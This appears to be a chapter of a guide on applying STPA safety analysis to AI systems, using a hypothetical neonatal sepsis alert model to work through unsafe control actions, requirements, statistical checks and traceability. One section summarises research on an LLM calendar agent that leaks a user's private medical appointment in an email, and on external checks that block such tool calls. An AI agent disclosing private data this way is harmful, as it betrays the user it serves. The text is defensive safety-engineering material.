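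For AI, the choice of variables is probably a bigger problem than the number of rows. A few named states describe the valve's situation fairly well, but an infant's condition changes gradually and in many respects at once, so analysts have to divide it into categories. Even a complete context table covers only the variables they chose, so it may leave out something that matters, such as whether a monitor has come loose.

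### The hospital's 16 cells

The table below has 16 cells, one for each combination of the hospital's four control actions and the four UCA types. Each row gives the source and the action, and each column gives the type, so the cells contain only the context and the link to a hazard. The entries are hypothetical, although those for alerts and tests largely follow the UCAs that Rismani and colleagues list for clinical use of the Dutch model.

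| Control action | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model sends an alert | **UCA-1:** while sepsis develops [H-1] | **UCA-4:** when the infant does not have sepsis [H-2]<br>**UCA-5:** when clinicians already get so many alerts that they overlook some [H-1] | **UCA-6:** hours after the first signs appear in the data [H-1] | None: an alert is a single message |
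| A clinician orders a test | **UCA-7:** while sepsis develops [H-1] | **UCA-8:** when nothing suggests an infection [H-2] | **UCA-9:** hours after an alert for an infant with sepsis [H-1]<br>**UCA-10:** too early for the laboratory to detect the infection [H-1] | None: an order is a single instruction |
| The development team sets the alert threshold | **UCA-11:** when the mix of patients on the ward has changed [H-1, H-2] | **UCA-2:** so high that developing cases fall below it [H-1]<br>**UCA-12:** so low that healthy infants often set off alerts [H-2] | **UCA-13:** before telling clinicians that fewer infants will set off alerts [H-1] | None: a threshold stays in force until the team sets another, so UCA-11 covers one that stays too long |
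| The committee approves an update | **UCA-14:** when the update corrects a tendency to miss cases [H-1] | **UCA-3:** without revalidation on this ward [H-1, H-2] | **UCA-15:** before checking who can read the data that the new version sends out [H-3] | **UCA-16:** approval continues after reports of missed cases [H-1] |

"Revalidation" in UCA-3 means testing the new version on data from this ward's patients. An update that works well at the hospital where the developers tested it may give systematically lower scores here, which would make the old threshold too high.

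Only four of the 16 UCAs belong to the model, and the rest belong to the clinicians, the development team and the committee. One UCA can also cause another. For example, a threshold that is too high (UCA-2) will leave some infants without an alert (UCA-1), and a clinician who has come to rely on alerts may then not order a test (UCA-7).

Leveson and Thomas ask analysts to recheck every cell marked not applicable. If the hospital replaced its messages with an alarm that sounds until someone silences it, the first "none" would be wrong, because an alarm that stopped by itself after a minute could go unheard. They also ask analysts to write any unusual reasoning beside the UCA. UCA-10 needs such a comment because an infant with a premature test has technically been tested. Its link to H-1 holds only if "untested" includes infants whose only test came too early to detect anything.

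### Three kinds of unsafe control action in AI systems

Rismani and colleagues found that this step of STPA needs little modification for AI, but that whether an AI-related action is unsafe often depends on the social setting rather than on technical timing. In the image-generator case, for example, a team responsible for ethical and legal safeguards may deliver its requirements for filtering the training data "too late" for the product team's schedule, possibly because it has too many reviews to do.

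They sort the UCAs from their three cases into three kinds. *Functional* UCAs, the most common, occur when a controller malfunctions, such as an insulin pump that fails to release the required dose. The second kind comes from *poor design decisions or misuse*, such as developers choosing a bad threshold for a safety filter. The third comes from poor *communication or coordination*, such as model developers receiving incomplete safety requirements. The 17 UCAs for the insulin pump mainly concern too much or too little insulin, while many of the 22 for the image generator's training data involve poor coordination between two teams.

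In the hospital, UCA-2 is a poor design decision, UCA-13 is a failure of communication, and UCA-1 looks functional but could belong to any of the three kinds. The model might fail to send an alert because its assessment of the infant was wrong, because the developers set the threshold too high, or because nobody told them that the ward had changed its monitors. These labels describe why an action was unsafe, which analysts are not supposed to settle until the next step, so they work better at the end, as a reminder to look for all three kinds. A team that lists only functional UCAs has probably not examined its own meetings and deadlines closely enough.

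### Systems with open-ended uses

The sepsis model does one job, so its control actions fit into a short table. A general-purpose language model may draft contracts and also answer medical questions. Its output might be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, and nobody can list all the settings.

Rismani and colleagues propose a narrower boundary, such as the single storyboard to which they confined their image generator. Within it, they could name three control actions: the client tells the filmmaker what the video should contain, the filmmaker gives the generator prompts, and the finished video conveys a message to viewers. Their nine unsafe control actions include vague or missing goals from the client, which could lead to a video the client didn't want.

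*Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024) also starts from one concrete use. Military staffs write planning orders that can each run to more than 100 pages, and a language model might save time by answering questions about them. Schulker observes that AI safety advice and tools are plentiful, but that it is hard to know which ones matter for a given use. With a use this specific, analysts can name the officer who asks, the document containing the right answer, and the decision a wrong answer would affect.

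Narrowing the boundary suits an organisation that puts a model to one use, but it helps the company that supplies the model to everyone less. In the PHASE study, the lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each of the three image-generator boundaries. A supplier could spend that long on each of its most dangerous uses but not on thousands of uses, and one it never analysed may be the one that goes wrong. The supplier can at least analyse what it controls for all users, such as the training data, the safety filters and the decision to release. Even then, context matters, because a filter strict enough for one group of users may block another group's legitimate requests.

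The list of control actions may not stay fixed either. PHASE warns that some generative systems develop new capabilities, which could amount to new control actions missing from the diagram. For an AI agent that carries out tasks on a computer, analysts could start from its permissions, such as reading files, sending messages or spending money, instead of its uses. The list of permissions is finite and the owner can shorten it, but the contexts in which the agent might use each one remain open-ended. None of the cases that Rismani and colleagues studied involved an agent, and Barrett and colleagues leave systems with several AI agents to later work.

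Barrett and colleagues also consider AI so advanced that no control structure could keep it within safe limits. They argue that drawing the structure could still be worthwhile, because it may help designers understand that they should not build the system.

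## Writing requirements that can be checked and traced back

If an analysis stops at unsafe control actions, engineers know what to prevent but can't show that they have prevented it. Analysts still have to turn each unsafe control action into a constraint, use the loss scenarios to work out requirements, and decide how to check each requirement. The PHASE guideline by Rismani and colleagues covers this work briefly, in one paragraph, and treats writing requirements as out of scope. The hospital's constraints, requirements and test results below are therefore invented, like its hazards and unsafe control actions.

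### Inverting the unsafe control actions

Leveson and Thomas, for example, turn the UCA "the brake controller brakes too late after touchdown" into the constraint "the brake controller must brake within TBD seconds of touchdown", where TBD means "to be determined". They write constraints with "must" or "must not" and keep "shall" for requirements. Many organisations don't allow negative requirements, but rewriting a prohibition as a positive statement can lose information.

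The same step gives the hospital three constraints, each with a link to its UCA:

- C-1: The model must send an alert while sepsis develops in an untested infant [UCA-1].
- C-2: The development team must not set the alert threshold so high that developing cases fall below it [UCA-2].
- C-3: The committee must not approve an update without revalidation on this ward [UCA-3].

This takes a few minutes, and the difficulty appears only when the analysts also invert UCA-4, the false alert: "The model must not send an alert when the infant does not have sepsis." A model that always satisfied both this constraint and C-1 would be a perfect diagnostic test. Early sepsis looks too much like other conditions for such a test to be possible, so the hospital has to decide how often it will tolerate a violation of each constraint. The constraints are still worth writing down in absolute form because they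 show what the hospital gave up by tolerating violations.

Leveson and Thomas distrust requirements that set a failure rate. They cite an aviation example which requires that an aircraft lose all wheel braking during landing or an abandoned take-off less than once in two million flights. They argue that such figures made sense when brakes consisted of hardware with known failure rates, but that nobody can ensure them now that brakes depend on software. The arithmetic supports them for a rate this low, because testers would need about six million flights without a failure to be 95% confident of meeting it.

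The objection is only partly right for the sepsis model. A detection rate of 90% is coarse enough to estimate from a few hundred cases, and there is no obvious alternative to a rate when the task itself is uncertain. But the estimate holds only for infants like those in the test. If the ward starts admitting smaller or sicker infants, the rate may change even if the software does not.

### From loss scenarios to requirements

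A constraint doesn't specify why a controller might violate it, and the fix depends on the reason. In one scenario from Leveson and Thomas, automatic brakes stay off after landing because their controller never receives the signal that the aircraft has touched down. That signal may be missing because the wheels are sliding on a wet runway, a filter delays the speed signal, a crosswind landing produces conflicting signals, or a sensor has failed. A more reliable sensor would help only in the last case.

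Rismani and colleagues expect an analyst to find two to five scenarios for each UCA without much trouble. The resulting requirements may be technical (a ban on using certain data), institutional (a rule about how two teams communicate), or regulatory (an outside assessment before release).

Rismani and colleagues list several hazards in the Dutch model's training data, including clinical measurements that exist only because a physician already suspected sepsis. Such measurements could lead to UCA-1, the missing alert. If nurses take an extra blood sample when an infant looks ill, a model trained on their records could learn to associate the extra sample with sepsis. It would do well on old records, but on the ward it would send no alert until someone had already suspected illness and taken the sample, when the alert would be of little use.

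Two requirements that are not obvious from C-1 alone follow from this scenario. The development team shall leave out measurements that clinicians take only on suspicion. Whoever tests the model shall count an alert as a detection only if it comes before a clinician orders a test.

In the scenario for UCA-2, the development team raises the threshold because the hospital's feedback leaves out missed cases. In the scenario for UCA-3, the committee approves a supplier's new version because it performed well at another hospital. The UCA-3 scenario belongs to a class that Rismani and colleagues consider particular to AI, in which retraining, updates or wider use outpace the existing safeguards.

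Some scenarios involve no UCA. For example, the model might send its alert on time while the ward's network is down. UCA-1 has not occurred, because the model sent the alert, but the infant still goes untested. A requirement to report undelivered alerts within a minute would therefore trace through its scenario directly to H-1. Anyone who expects every requirement to trace to a UCA would wrongly treat this one as an orphan.

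### Three requirements and the reasons for them

The hospital adopts these requirements:

- R-1: The model shall detect at least 90% of confirmed cases on the ward [UCA-1].
- R-2: The development team shall change the alert threshold only with the committee's approval, given after the team has measured R-1 again [UCA-2].
- R-3: The development team shall revalidate each update on local cases before the committee approves it [UCA-3].

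"Detect" means, as above, that the model raises an alert before any clinician orders a test. "Confirmed" means that the laboratory has found bacteria in the infant's blood. Two testers using these definitions on the same records should get the same count, which is largely what makes a requirement checkable. But if the model misses a case and the clinicians treat the infant without confirming the infection, the case isn't counted and the model looks better than it is. The analysts should therefore record the assumption that the laboratory confirms nearly all cases, including those without an alert.

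They also need to record where the 90% came from. In some of their tables, Leveson and Thomas put a rationale next to each constraint, and the quality varies. One constraint forbids the anti-skid system from releasing the brakes while the aircraft taxis slowly. The rationale is that the system recognises a skid partly by slow wheel rotation, which also occurs in slow taxiing. An engineer who later replaces the sensor can use this to work out whether the constraint still matters. Another rationale is only that a violation "could result in overspeed or runway overshoot", which is already clear from the link to the hazard.

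A useful rationale for R-1 would name the people who chose 90%, the other figures they considered and the number of false alerts they expected at that level. It would also state that R-1 is weaker than C-1, because a model that misses one case in ten still meets R-1. The record should show who accepted that miss rate and what protects the infants it misses. If they are protected because clinicians keep ordering tests on their own judgement, that needs a requirement too.

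Even with good definitions, all three requirements are incomplete. A model that sends an alert for every infant satisfies R-1, so the hospital also needs a requirement that limits false alerts, derived from UCA-4 and UCA-12. R-2 has the same gap. Lowering the threshold can only raise the detection rate, so measuring R-1 again will never rule out a threshold that is too low.

R-2 also changes the system, because the committee used to approve only updates and now approves thresholds as well. Approving thresholds is a new control action, so the analysts have to apply the four UCA types to it. One foreseeable UCA is that the committee, which meets once a month, delays a lower threshold while the model is missing cases [H-1]. A sensible amendment would let the team lower the threshold at once and seek approval afterwards.

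R-3 requires the team to "revalidate" but doesn't set a pass mark, so the team could record a very poor result and still meet the requirement. If R-1 were the pass mark and the current version hadn't been shown to meet it either, the committee might have to reject an update that catches more cases, which is UCA-14. A better rule would compare both versions on the same cases and base approval on the difference.

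R-2 and R-3 are at least simple to check. For every threshold change, an auditor or a program could compare the dates of the measurement, the approval and the change, and a single change in the wrong order violates R-2. In *A System-Theoretic Safety Engineering Approach for Software-Intensive Systems*, Abdulkhaleq translates STPA constraints into linear temporal logic, a notation for stating what must always hold and in what order events must happen. A program called a model checker then searches a model of the software for violations of these statements, and other algorithms generate test cases. Abdulkhaleq tried the approach on a cruise control system at BMW and parts of it on a fully automated vehicle at Continental. It would suit R-2 well because R-2 concerns the order of recorded events, but it would not suit R-1, which depends on whether an infant has sepsis, something no program in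 the hospital can look up at the time.

### Ninety detections in a hundred cases

Suppose the development team collects 100 confirmed cases from the ward and finds that the model detected 90 of them. This apparent pass doesn't by itself show that the model meets R-1, because R-1 is about the model's detection rate in general, and another 100 infants would probably have given a somewhat different count.

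A 95% Wilson interval gives a range for that underlying rate. It contains every rate at which the observed count would lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the expected one. If *p* is the share of cases detected, *n* the number of cases and *z* = 1.96, the two ends of the interval are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 100, this becomes (0.919 ± 0.062) / 1.038, or about 83% to 94%. The result is compatible with a model that misses anywhere from 6 to 17 cases in 100. So the evidence does not yet establish R-1, but it doesn't refute it either, and whoever fills in a record that offers only "pass" and "fail" will tend to make the wrong entry.

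The model would have to detect 96 of the 100 cases for the lower end of the interval to reach 90%. If it detected 93%, the team would need about 385 cases. A ward with 20 confirmed cases a year would take about 19 years to collect them. If the true rate is exactly 90%, the lower end will usually stay below the target however many cases the team collects, because more cases will only narrow the interval around 90%.

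The hospital has three options, each with a drawback. It could pool its cases with those of similar wards, but it would then be relying on results from elsewhere, which R-3 is supposed to prevent. It could lower the target to 80%, which the existing evidence would support, but any auditor will be suspicious of a target lowered after the result is known. Or it could keep the 90% target, use the model for a limited period on the existing evidence, and record who made that decision. The last option seems the most honest, provided that clinicians don't become less careful during that period.

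The interval assumes the cases are independent, which they are not if 15 of them come from one outbreak. It also fails if the team chose the threshold by trying values on the same 100 infants, because the threshold would then fit those infants better than future ones. When the team measures R-1 again for R-2, it can apply the new threshold to stored risk scores without waiting for new patients, but the scores should come from cases it did not use to choose the threshold.

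### The trace table

The table collects the links for the three requirements as they stand when the hospital first puts the model into use.

| | R-1 | R-2 | R-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | L-1, L-3 | L-1, L-3 | L-1, L-2, L-3 |
| Hazards | H-1 | H-1 | H-1, H-2 |
| Unsafe control action | UCA-1: no alert while sepsis develops | UCA-2: threshold too high | UCA-3: update approved without revalidation |
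| Loss scenario | Model relies on measurements that clinicians take only on suspicion | Team hears about false alerts but not missed cases | Committee relies on results from another hospital |
| Constraint | C-1 | C-2 | C-3 |
| Requirement | Detect at least 90% of confirmed cases on the ward | Change threshold only with approval, after measuring R-1 again | Revalidate each update on local cases |
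| Main assumption | Laboratory confirms nearly all cases | Team receives the laboratory's list of confirmed infections | Supplier announces every update |
| Check | Share of confirmed cases detected, with 95% interval | Dates of measurement, approval and change | Dates and results of revalidation; date of approval |
| Result | 90 of 100; 83% to 94%; not yet established | No threshold change so far | No update so far |

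Tracing forward from the losses reveals a missing requirement that the table doesn't show. L-4, the loss of patient privacy, leads to H-3 and from there to UCA-15, where the committee approves an update before checking who can read the data it sends out, but no requirement addresses UCA-15. The hospital therefore has nothing in place against a privacy breach, and someone looking only at three well-documented requirements could easily overlook this.

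The columns make the chain look tidier than it is. All three requirements lead to L-1, and R-3 leads to it through two hazards. R-2 depends on the measurement in R-1. The network failure adds another requirement under H-1, and the false alerts will add at least one under H-2. In a larger example, Leveson and Thomas divide eight responsibilities for braking among the wheel brakes, the brake controller and the flight crew. Seven of them trace to the same constraint, that the aircraft must slow down within a set time of landing or abandoning a take-off, and two of those seven also trace to a second constraint.

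The links have to be many-to-many because one danger usually has several causes, controlled by different people, and one precaution can work against several dangers. If the supplier promised never to update the model again, R-3's only listed UCA would be gone, and R-3 would seem pointless. But before removing a requirement with several links, an engineer has to check every one of them. Counting links doesn't show whether a UCA is fully covered, because a UCA with four requirements may still have a fifth cause that none of them addresses.

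### Requirements that a program can enforce

The hospital can measure how well the model meets C-1 but cannot enforce it, because that would require already knowing whether an infant has sepsis, which is what the model is for. When an AI agent could cause harm through its tool use, however, a separate program may be able to block the harmful action every time. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tries to derive from STPA requirements that can be enforced this way.

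The paper's example is an agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar. A language model decides what to do, using three tools which can list events, change an event and send an email. In the scenario, the user enters a noon appointment for the treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a meeting with a colleague called Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the agent reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues. No attacker is involved, and each tool works as designed.

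Doshi and colleagues start with what stakeholders value and derive the losses from that. The user values privacy, so leaking private information is a loss. The other people at a meeting value timely communication, so hearing late about changes is another. The researchers then ask which behaviours could lead to these losses, such as putting private information in an email, and which losses are important enough to address. This shortened form of STPA has no control structure and doesn't search through the four UCA types, so a reader can't tell how many other dangerous behaviours it left out.

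Two requirements follow from it. REQ1 limits notification emails to essential details of the event (time, location, title and description) and excludes private information, such as personal reasons for a change, unless the user has explicitly authorised it. REQ2 requires the agent to notify all other attendees promptly whenever it updates an event.

A language model can interpret both requirements, but nobody can verify them in this form, since a program would have to know what is "private" and how soon is "promptly". Doshi and colleagues therefore refine them into two formal specifications:

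- SPEC1 treats all details of an event as private to people who are not attending it. Information derived from private information is at least as private. No email may contain anything private to its recipient, and users can explicitly confirm privacy labels.
- SPEC2 requires each update to be followed directly by one email to every attendee.

SPEC1 restricts where information may flow, and SPEC2 restricts the order of actions. The refinement in SPEC1 is useful because it replaces a judgement about whether an appointment is embarrassing with a check of whether Bob is on its list of attendees. However, the rule also hides harmless appointments, such as a trip to the dentist.

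Refining the requirements into specifications also loses some of their meaning. REQ1 allows only *essential* details, while SPEC1 allows an email full of irrelevant facts as long as none is private to the reader. REQ2 covers all *other* attendees, but SPEC2 omits the word "other". These are small slips, but they show why the link between a requirement and its specification should note what the specification leaves out. A tester who checked only the two specifications would report that the agent meets both requirements, which would be wrong on a strict reading.

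For enforcement, Doshi and colleagues propose four tiers:

| Tier | Effect | In the calendar agent |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Refuses an action | Private data flowing into an email |
| Mustlist | Requires an action | One email to each attendee after an update |
| Allowlist | Permits an action without asking the user | The first confirmation email to each attendee after an update |
| Confirmation | Makes an action wait for the user's consent | Including private information in an email |

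Developers can use the tiers to decide how much freedom the agent gets. A cautious company might block all emails once the agent has listed the user's events. A more relaxed one might let the agent use approved templates, or require confirmation only when the recipient is outside the company. The last two tiers are meant to keep confirmation requests rare, because people who see too many start approving them without reading.

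Doshi and colleagues want a program outside the agent to inspect each tool call before it runs, so that safety doesn't depend on the agent's obedience. The program would need labels on the data, so they propose extending the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, to require labels for what each tool can do, how confidential its data are and how far others can trust its output. If a label is "unsure", the program can ask the user. Labels from a company's own tools are probably reliable, but tools from an open market would need some form of certification.

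To test the idea, they modelled the extended protocol in Alloy, a language for describing systems in formal logic. The model represents the steps an agent takes, the tools and the labelled messages between them. It defines a leak as private data reaching a tool that isn't authorized to receive it. Alloy checked every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed size and quickly found leaks without the rules, but none once the rules were added. The rules still allowed harmless sequences, such as creating an event, moving it and telling the participants.

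This check covers a design on paper and did not involve a language model. "Every possible sequence" means every sequence within the bound, so the check could miss a leak that needs a longer one. It also assumes the labels are correct, so a private note labelled public would pass through. Doshi and colleagues left for later work both building the program that intercepts tool calls and measuring how often it would interrupt users. Their check does show, before anyone writes the code, that the rules are consistent with each other and with useful work.

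They limit the approach to agents with a single task, arguing that nobody can state precise safety requirements for an agent that does everything. The hospital could use the approach for H-3. A program can enforce a rule that no patient data may leave the hospital through an update, provided the data are labeled correctly, and that rule would fill the gap under L-4.

### A chain that ends in missing documents

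*E-LENS* follows its chain further than most published examples, from losses all the way to requirements with a method of verification for each. It applies STPA to ethical principles and renames some of the items, so that an unsafe control action becomes an "unethical AI action" (UAIA). The paper works out one principle, transparency, in detail. This is the chain for explanations:

| Item | Content |
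|---|---|
| L6 | Loss of the ability to explain a particular choice in a way all users understand |
| H7 | Explanations of the model or its outputs are wrong |
| UAIA101 | The AI system provides the wrong explanation |
| EC101 (constraint) | The AI system must not provide the wrong explanation |
| R101.1 | Display explanations beside the outcomes (check: demonstration) |
| R101.2 | Display how faithful the explanations are (check: algorithmic evaluation) |
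| R101.3 | Confirm that the data used to evaluate faithfulness resemble the real inputs (check: black-box testing) |
| R101.4 | Document the methods of explanation and evaluation (check: demonstration) |

An explanation is "faithful" if the factors it presents as important really were important to the model's output. Four causal scenarios and four design recommendations link UAIA101 to the requirements. Every item has an identifier, and an auditor could easily follow the links in either direction.

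The content is less satisfactory. H7, UAIA101 and EC101 are nearly the same sentence, and UAIA101 has no context, so it doesn't specify when a wrong explanation would be dangerous or to whom. The requirements also don't ensure that EC101 is met. If a system displayed a wrong explanation with a low faithfulness score beside it, and had been evaluated on suitable data and carefully documented, it would meet all four requirements and still violate EC101. The requirements need a minimum score, or a rule about what happens when the score is low. R101.1 addresses a different danger, that the system gives no explanation at all, for which *E-LENS* has a separate entry.

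Four of the eight losses for transparency (L1 to L4) are missing documentation of the data, the training and testing method, the test data, and the system's decisions. The corresponding hazards (H1 to H4) largely repeat them. For example, the loss is losing the documentation on data collection, and the hazard is not having obtained it. Two more losses are missing evaluations of explanations. Because losses are at the top of the chain, an analyst who traces a requirement back to one of these six can get no further than a missing document or evaluation.

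*E-LENS* is defensible here, since a loss can be anything that stakeholders refuse to accept, and regulators do sometimes insist on documents. L6 is also easier to accept as a loss, because people may want to know why a machine turned them down even if knowing changes nothing. But almost everyone who wants a description of a test set wants it because its absence could hide something worse, and the chain should include that worse outcome. Otherwise the developer can't judge how good the document has to be, and may reasonably conclude that any document will do. One of the constraints requires only that lost documentation be written again.

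The paper's case study applies the *E-LENS* platform to a program that shortlists job applicants. The assessment uses questionnaires and measurements of fairness and explanation quality. Validators and regulators comment on the supplier's answers until they are satisfied, and the platform then produces a report. The paper gives no measured results for the program, so readers can't tell whether the process found or prevented anything. The chain also leaves out the applicants, who don't appear in the paper's worked-out list of losses.

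An analyst could fix this by starting with the harm to the applicant. The loss would be that a qualified applicant is unfairly denied a job, and the hazard would be that the program rejects applicants for reasons unrelated to the work. A missing record of the training data would then belong in a loss scenario in which the employer can't discover that the program learned from years of biased hiring. The requirement to keep that record would remain, and an engineer would know that it must include enough about past applicants and hiring decisions for somebody to find the bias.

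## Recording the links and keeping them current

The hospital's trace table shows the links as of the model's first day in use. A year later, the development team may have retrained the model, the ward may have new monitors, and the engineer who wrote R-1 may work elsewhere. Anyone who wants to rely on the table then needs to know the reasoning behind each link and whether somebody has checked it since the last change.

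### What a trace record holds

In STPA, a link is usually just an identifier in square brackets, such as [UCA-1]. This lets a reader follow the chain but not judge it. Here is a fuller record for R-1, with invented entries.

| Field | Entry for R-1 | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | R-1 | Two people may be discussing different requirements |
| Text | The model shall detect at least 90% of confirmed cases on the ward | Nobody can test it |
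| Link and its type | UCA-1; "reduces" | Readers may assume that R-1 rules UCA-1 out |
| Author | Head of the development team | Nobody knows whom to ask |
| Date | 12 January | An auditor can't tell whether the target came before the test result |
| Version | Requirement 1, for model 1.0 | A result for another model may look valid |
| Rationale | The committee rejected 95% because it expected twice as many false alerts | A later team can't judge whether 90% still makes sense |
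| Status | Approved; evidence incomplete | A draft looks the same as an approved requirement |

When an item has several links, each needs its own type, rationale and status, because one can become invalid while the others stay valid. According to *Natural Language Processing for Requirements Traceability* (2024), a change can alter which items a link connects, alter what the connection means, or remove the link. A change in meaning is easy to miss if the record doesn't include a type, because the link looks the same before and after. For example, the result of 90 detections in 100 cases is a check of R-1 for the first version of the model, but only a baseline for comparison once the team retrains the model.

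Identifiers should never be reused. If the hospital dropped H-3 and gave its number to another hazard, an old incident report that cites H-3 would point to the wrong hazard. The Eclipse Foundation numbers related constraints under a parent, such as CFC-3.1 and CFC-3.2 under CFC-3. This makes them easy to find, but the number can't replace a recorded link to each unsafe control action, since a constraint may address more than one.

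### Spreadsheets, dedicated tools and code

Raeisdanaei and colleagues note in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* that Microsoft Word and Excel are common tools for managing an STPA. A spreadsheet suits an analysis as small as the hospital's because physicians and parents can open it and comment on it. But "UCA-3" in a cell is only text. If someone deletes the row for UCA-3, R-3 will still cite it, and the spreadsheet will give no warning unless someone has built in a check.

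Dedicated tools store the items and links in a structure designed for them. Raeisdanaei and colleagues found surprisingly few for STPA. The main one they describe is a plugin from the University of Stuttgart, part of the XSTAMPP toolset. Its developers tried it in a case study with BMW and later added a model checker. Many companies already use general requirements tools such as IBM DOORS or Siemens Polarion, which have fields for trace links. Schlathölter (2026), in *ReqToCode*, objects that these links are stored outside the code they describe, so a developer can delete the function that implements a requirement and the tool will still show the requirement as implemented.

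A third option is to keep the analysis as code. Raeisdanaei and colleagues wrote a Python library in which every loss, hazard, unsafe control action and loss scenario is an object with set fields. The library can read control structures from diagrams drawn in a common online editor. Engineers can also connect the analysis to the product's software. In one example, the program creates a component only if the component lists at least one responsibility from the STPA.

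Teams usually keep code under version control, most often with git, which stores every change along with its author and date, so three of the fields in the record above take almost no extra work. Someone still has to write down the rationale, and the simplified hazard definition that Raeisdanaei and colleagues print has no field for it. Many of the people who should check the hospital's losses can't read Python, so the team would also have to produce a readable table after each change.

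The Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse Trustable Software Framework* takes a similar approach but isn't specific to STPA. A team writes short statements about its software, keeps them in git beside the code, and links them into a graph in which lower statements support higher ones. Experts review the statements and score their confidence in them, and the framework's tool uses those scores to calculate scores for the higher statements. Calling this "requirements as code" is useful up to a point, but the Eclipse Foundation warns that no program can test the argument's logic the way it can test code, so people have to decide whether each link is valid.

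Schlathölter ties the links most closely to the software. In this design, a program turns each requirement into a small piece of code, and developers refer to that piece wherever they implement or test the requirement. When the requirement's owner withdraws it, developers see warnings at each place that refers to it. After a grace period the piece is removed, and the software won't build until someone has dealt with every reference. The paper illustrates the idea with a generic example and reports no trial. A successful build would prove only that the requirement exists and that some code mentions it, so a developer could still attach R-1 to a function unrelated to detecting sepsis.

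The behaviour that R-1 restricts comes mostly from the AI model's learned numbers. The team can replace these without editing the surrounding program, and the build would still succeed. The hospital therefore needs to give the model file, the training data and the alert threshold their own version numbers, and link R-1's test result to a particular version of each.

### How the analysis grows, and how to prune it

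Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate how large an STPA can get. A small system with five components might have 20 control actions. Each action can have four types of UCA, which gives up to 80 UCAs, and each UCA can have four types of loss scenario, which gives up to 320 scenarios. If every UCA and scenario has just one link to an earlier item, the team has 400 links to maintain before it writes any requirements.

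By their figures, each control action adds at most four UCAs and 16 scenarios, so doubling the actions doubles the work. That is slower than the exponential growth they say is possible. But the number of actions can grow faster than the number of components, because a new component may interact with several old ones. The hospital has four control actions and 16 UCAs, so the same rule would give it 64 scenarios, which one person could keep up with. A company with hundreds of control actions will have to decide where to stop.

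If stakeholders have ranked their losses by severity, analysts can write full scenarios for the UCAs that lead to the worst losses and outline the rest. They can also merge scenarios that have the same cause and remedy. The hospital's network failure, for instance, needs only one entry even if it delays several kinds of message.

*SoK* (2026), a review of research on software traceability, recommends periodically reviewing existing links and removing those of low value, because they take effort to maintain and benefit hardly anyone. That is reasonable for ordinary software, but how often people use a link is a poor measure of its value in a safety analysis, where a link may go unused for ten years and then be badly needed after an accident.

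A pruned branch should therefore leave a stub. Suppose the hospital decides not to further analyse UCA-8 (a clinician orders a test although nothing suggests an infection). The stub would keep the identifier and the text, and record who made the decision, when and why, for example because the ward's protocol on blood samples already limits such tests. It should also state what would reopen the question, here a change to that protocol. Without this last entry, a decision that was right when it was made will probably stay in place after the facts behind it have changed.

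### Three coverage checks

With the links in a structured form, a program can count the gaps. Three shares are simple to calculate:

- Hazard coverage = hazards with at least one UCA ÷ all hazards
- UCA coverage = UCAs with at least one requirement ÷ all UCAs
- Evidence coverage = requirements with current evidence ÷ all requirements

The hospital's hazard coverage is 3 ÷ 3, or 100%, which is misleading. The only UCA for H-3, unauthorised people being able to read patient records, is UCA-15, which concerns updates to the model. The analysts left the person who controls everyday access to the records out of the control structure, so the analysis can't contain any UCA for that access, including the most obvious one: "The records administrator does not withdraw access when an employee leaves [H-3]." Without UCA-15, hazard coverage would have been 67% and somebody would have noticed the gap.

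UCA coverage is 3 ÷ 16, or 19%, because R-1, R-2 and R-3 address one UCA each. This number is less misleading, but it would fall to 3 ÷ 17, or 18%, if the analysts added the records administrator and the missing UCA, even though the analysis would have improved. A manager who rewards high percentages therefore gives the analysts a reason to stop looking for dangers. It would be better to list the uncovered UCAs, with the stubs separate from those that nobody has dealt with yet.

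Evidence coverage depends on what counts as evidence, so the hospital should settle the definition before calculating coverage. If any result for the current version counts, coverage is 1/3, because the hospital has measured R-1 but has had no threshold change or update to check against R-2 and R-3. If the evidence must show that the requirement is met, coverage is zero, because 90 detections in 100 cases did not establish that R-1 is met.

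All three shares measure completeness. Rempel (2016), in *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability*, sorts problems with trace records into completeness, appropriateness and correctness, and built a prototype that can repeat its checks whenever the software changes. A link from R-3 to the wrong UCA would count towards coverage just like a correct one, so somebody has to read both items to find the error.

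### Links that a change makes suspect

The Eclipse Foundation calls a statement or link *suspect* when it may no longer hold because something has changed since its last review. A suspect link may still be valid, but nobody should rely on it until a person has reviewed it again.

Three kinds of change matter most for the hospital's model:

| Change | What becomes suspect | What the hospital has to do |
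|---|---|---|
| The team retrains the model | The link from R-1 to its test result | Measure R-1 on the new version |
| The ward replaces its monitors | That link, and the scenarios about the model's data | Check how the model handles the new readings, then measure R-1 |
| Clinicians begin stopping antibiotics when the model's risk score is low | Most of the chain, including the list of hazards | Return to the hazards and the control structure |

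The third change is the most dangerous because it involves no edit to the model, the threshold or the code, so a tool that watches for edits won't flag it. Clinicians used to ignore a low score, but now it can lead them to withdraw treatment from an infant who needs it. None of the three hazards covers this, since H-1 is about infants who stay untested and H-2 is about infants who don't have sepsis. The test of R-1 doesn't cover it either, because it measured alerts for infants who hadn't been tested yet, and the infants at risk here are already receiving drugs.

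Rismani and colleagues found scenarios of this type, in which retraining, updates or new uses outpace the safeguards, in all their case studies. These scenarios can occur without any component failing. Rismani and colleagues call them unique to AI because traditional STPA deals with systems whose capabilities are fixed. "Unique" is too strong, because people also find new uses for ordinary software. But a text-to-image model that gains an ability after an update is harder to anticipate than a brake controller, and even its makers may not know about the ability. The researchers identified these scenarios by brainstorming over control diagrams, which shows that the scenarios are plausible but not how often they happen.

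They also often found feedback missing between teams. Model developers may work with a dataset that another group collected years earlier, and neither group hears about the other's changes. The same could happen when the hospital's equipment department replaces the monitors. A program can mark R-1 as suspect only if somebody enters the change, so each assumption in the trace table needs a named person who will hear of changes and report them.

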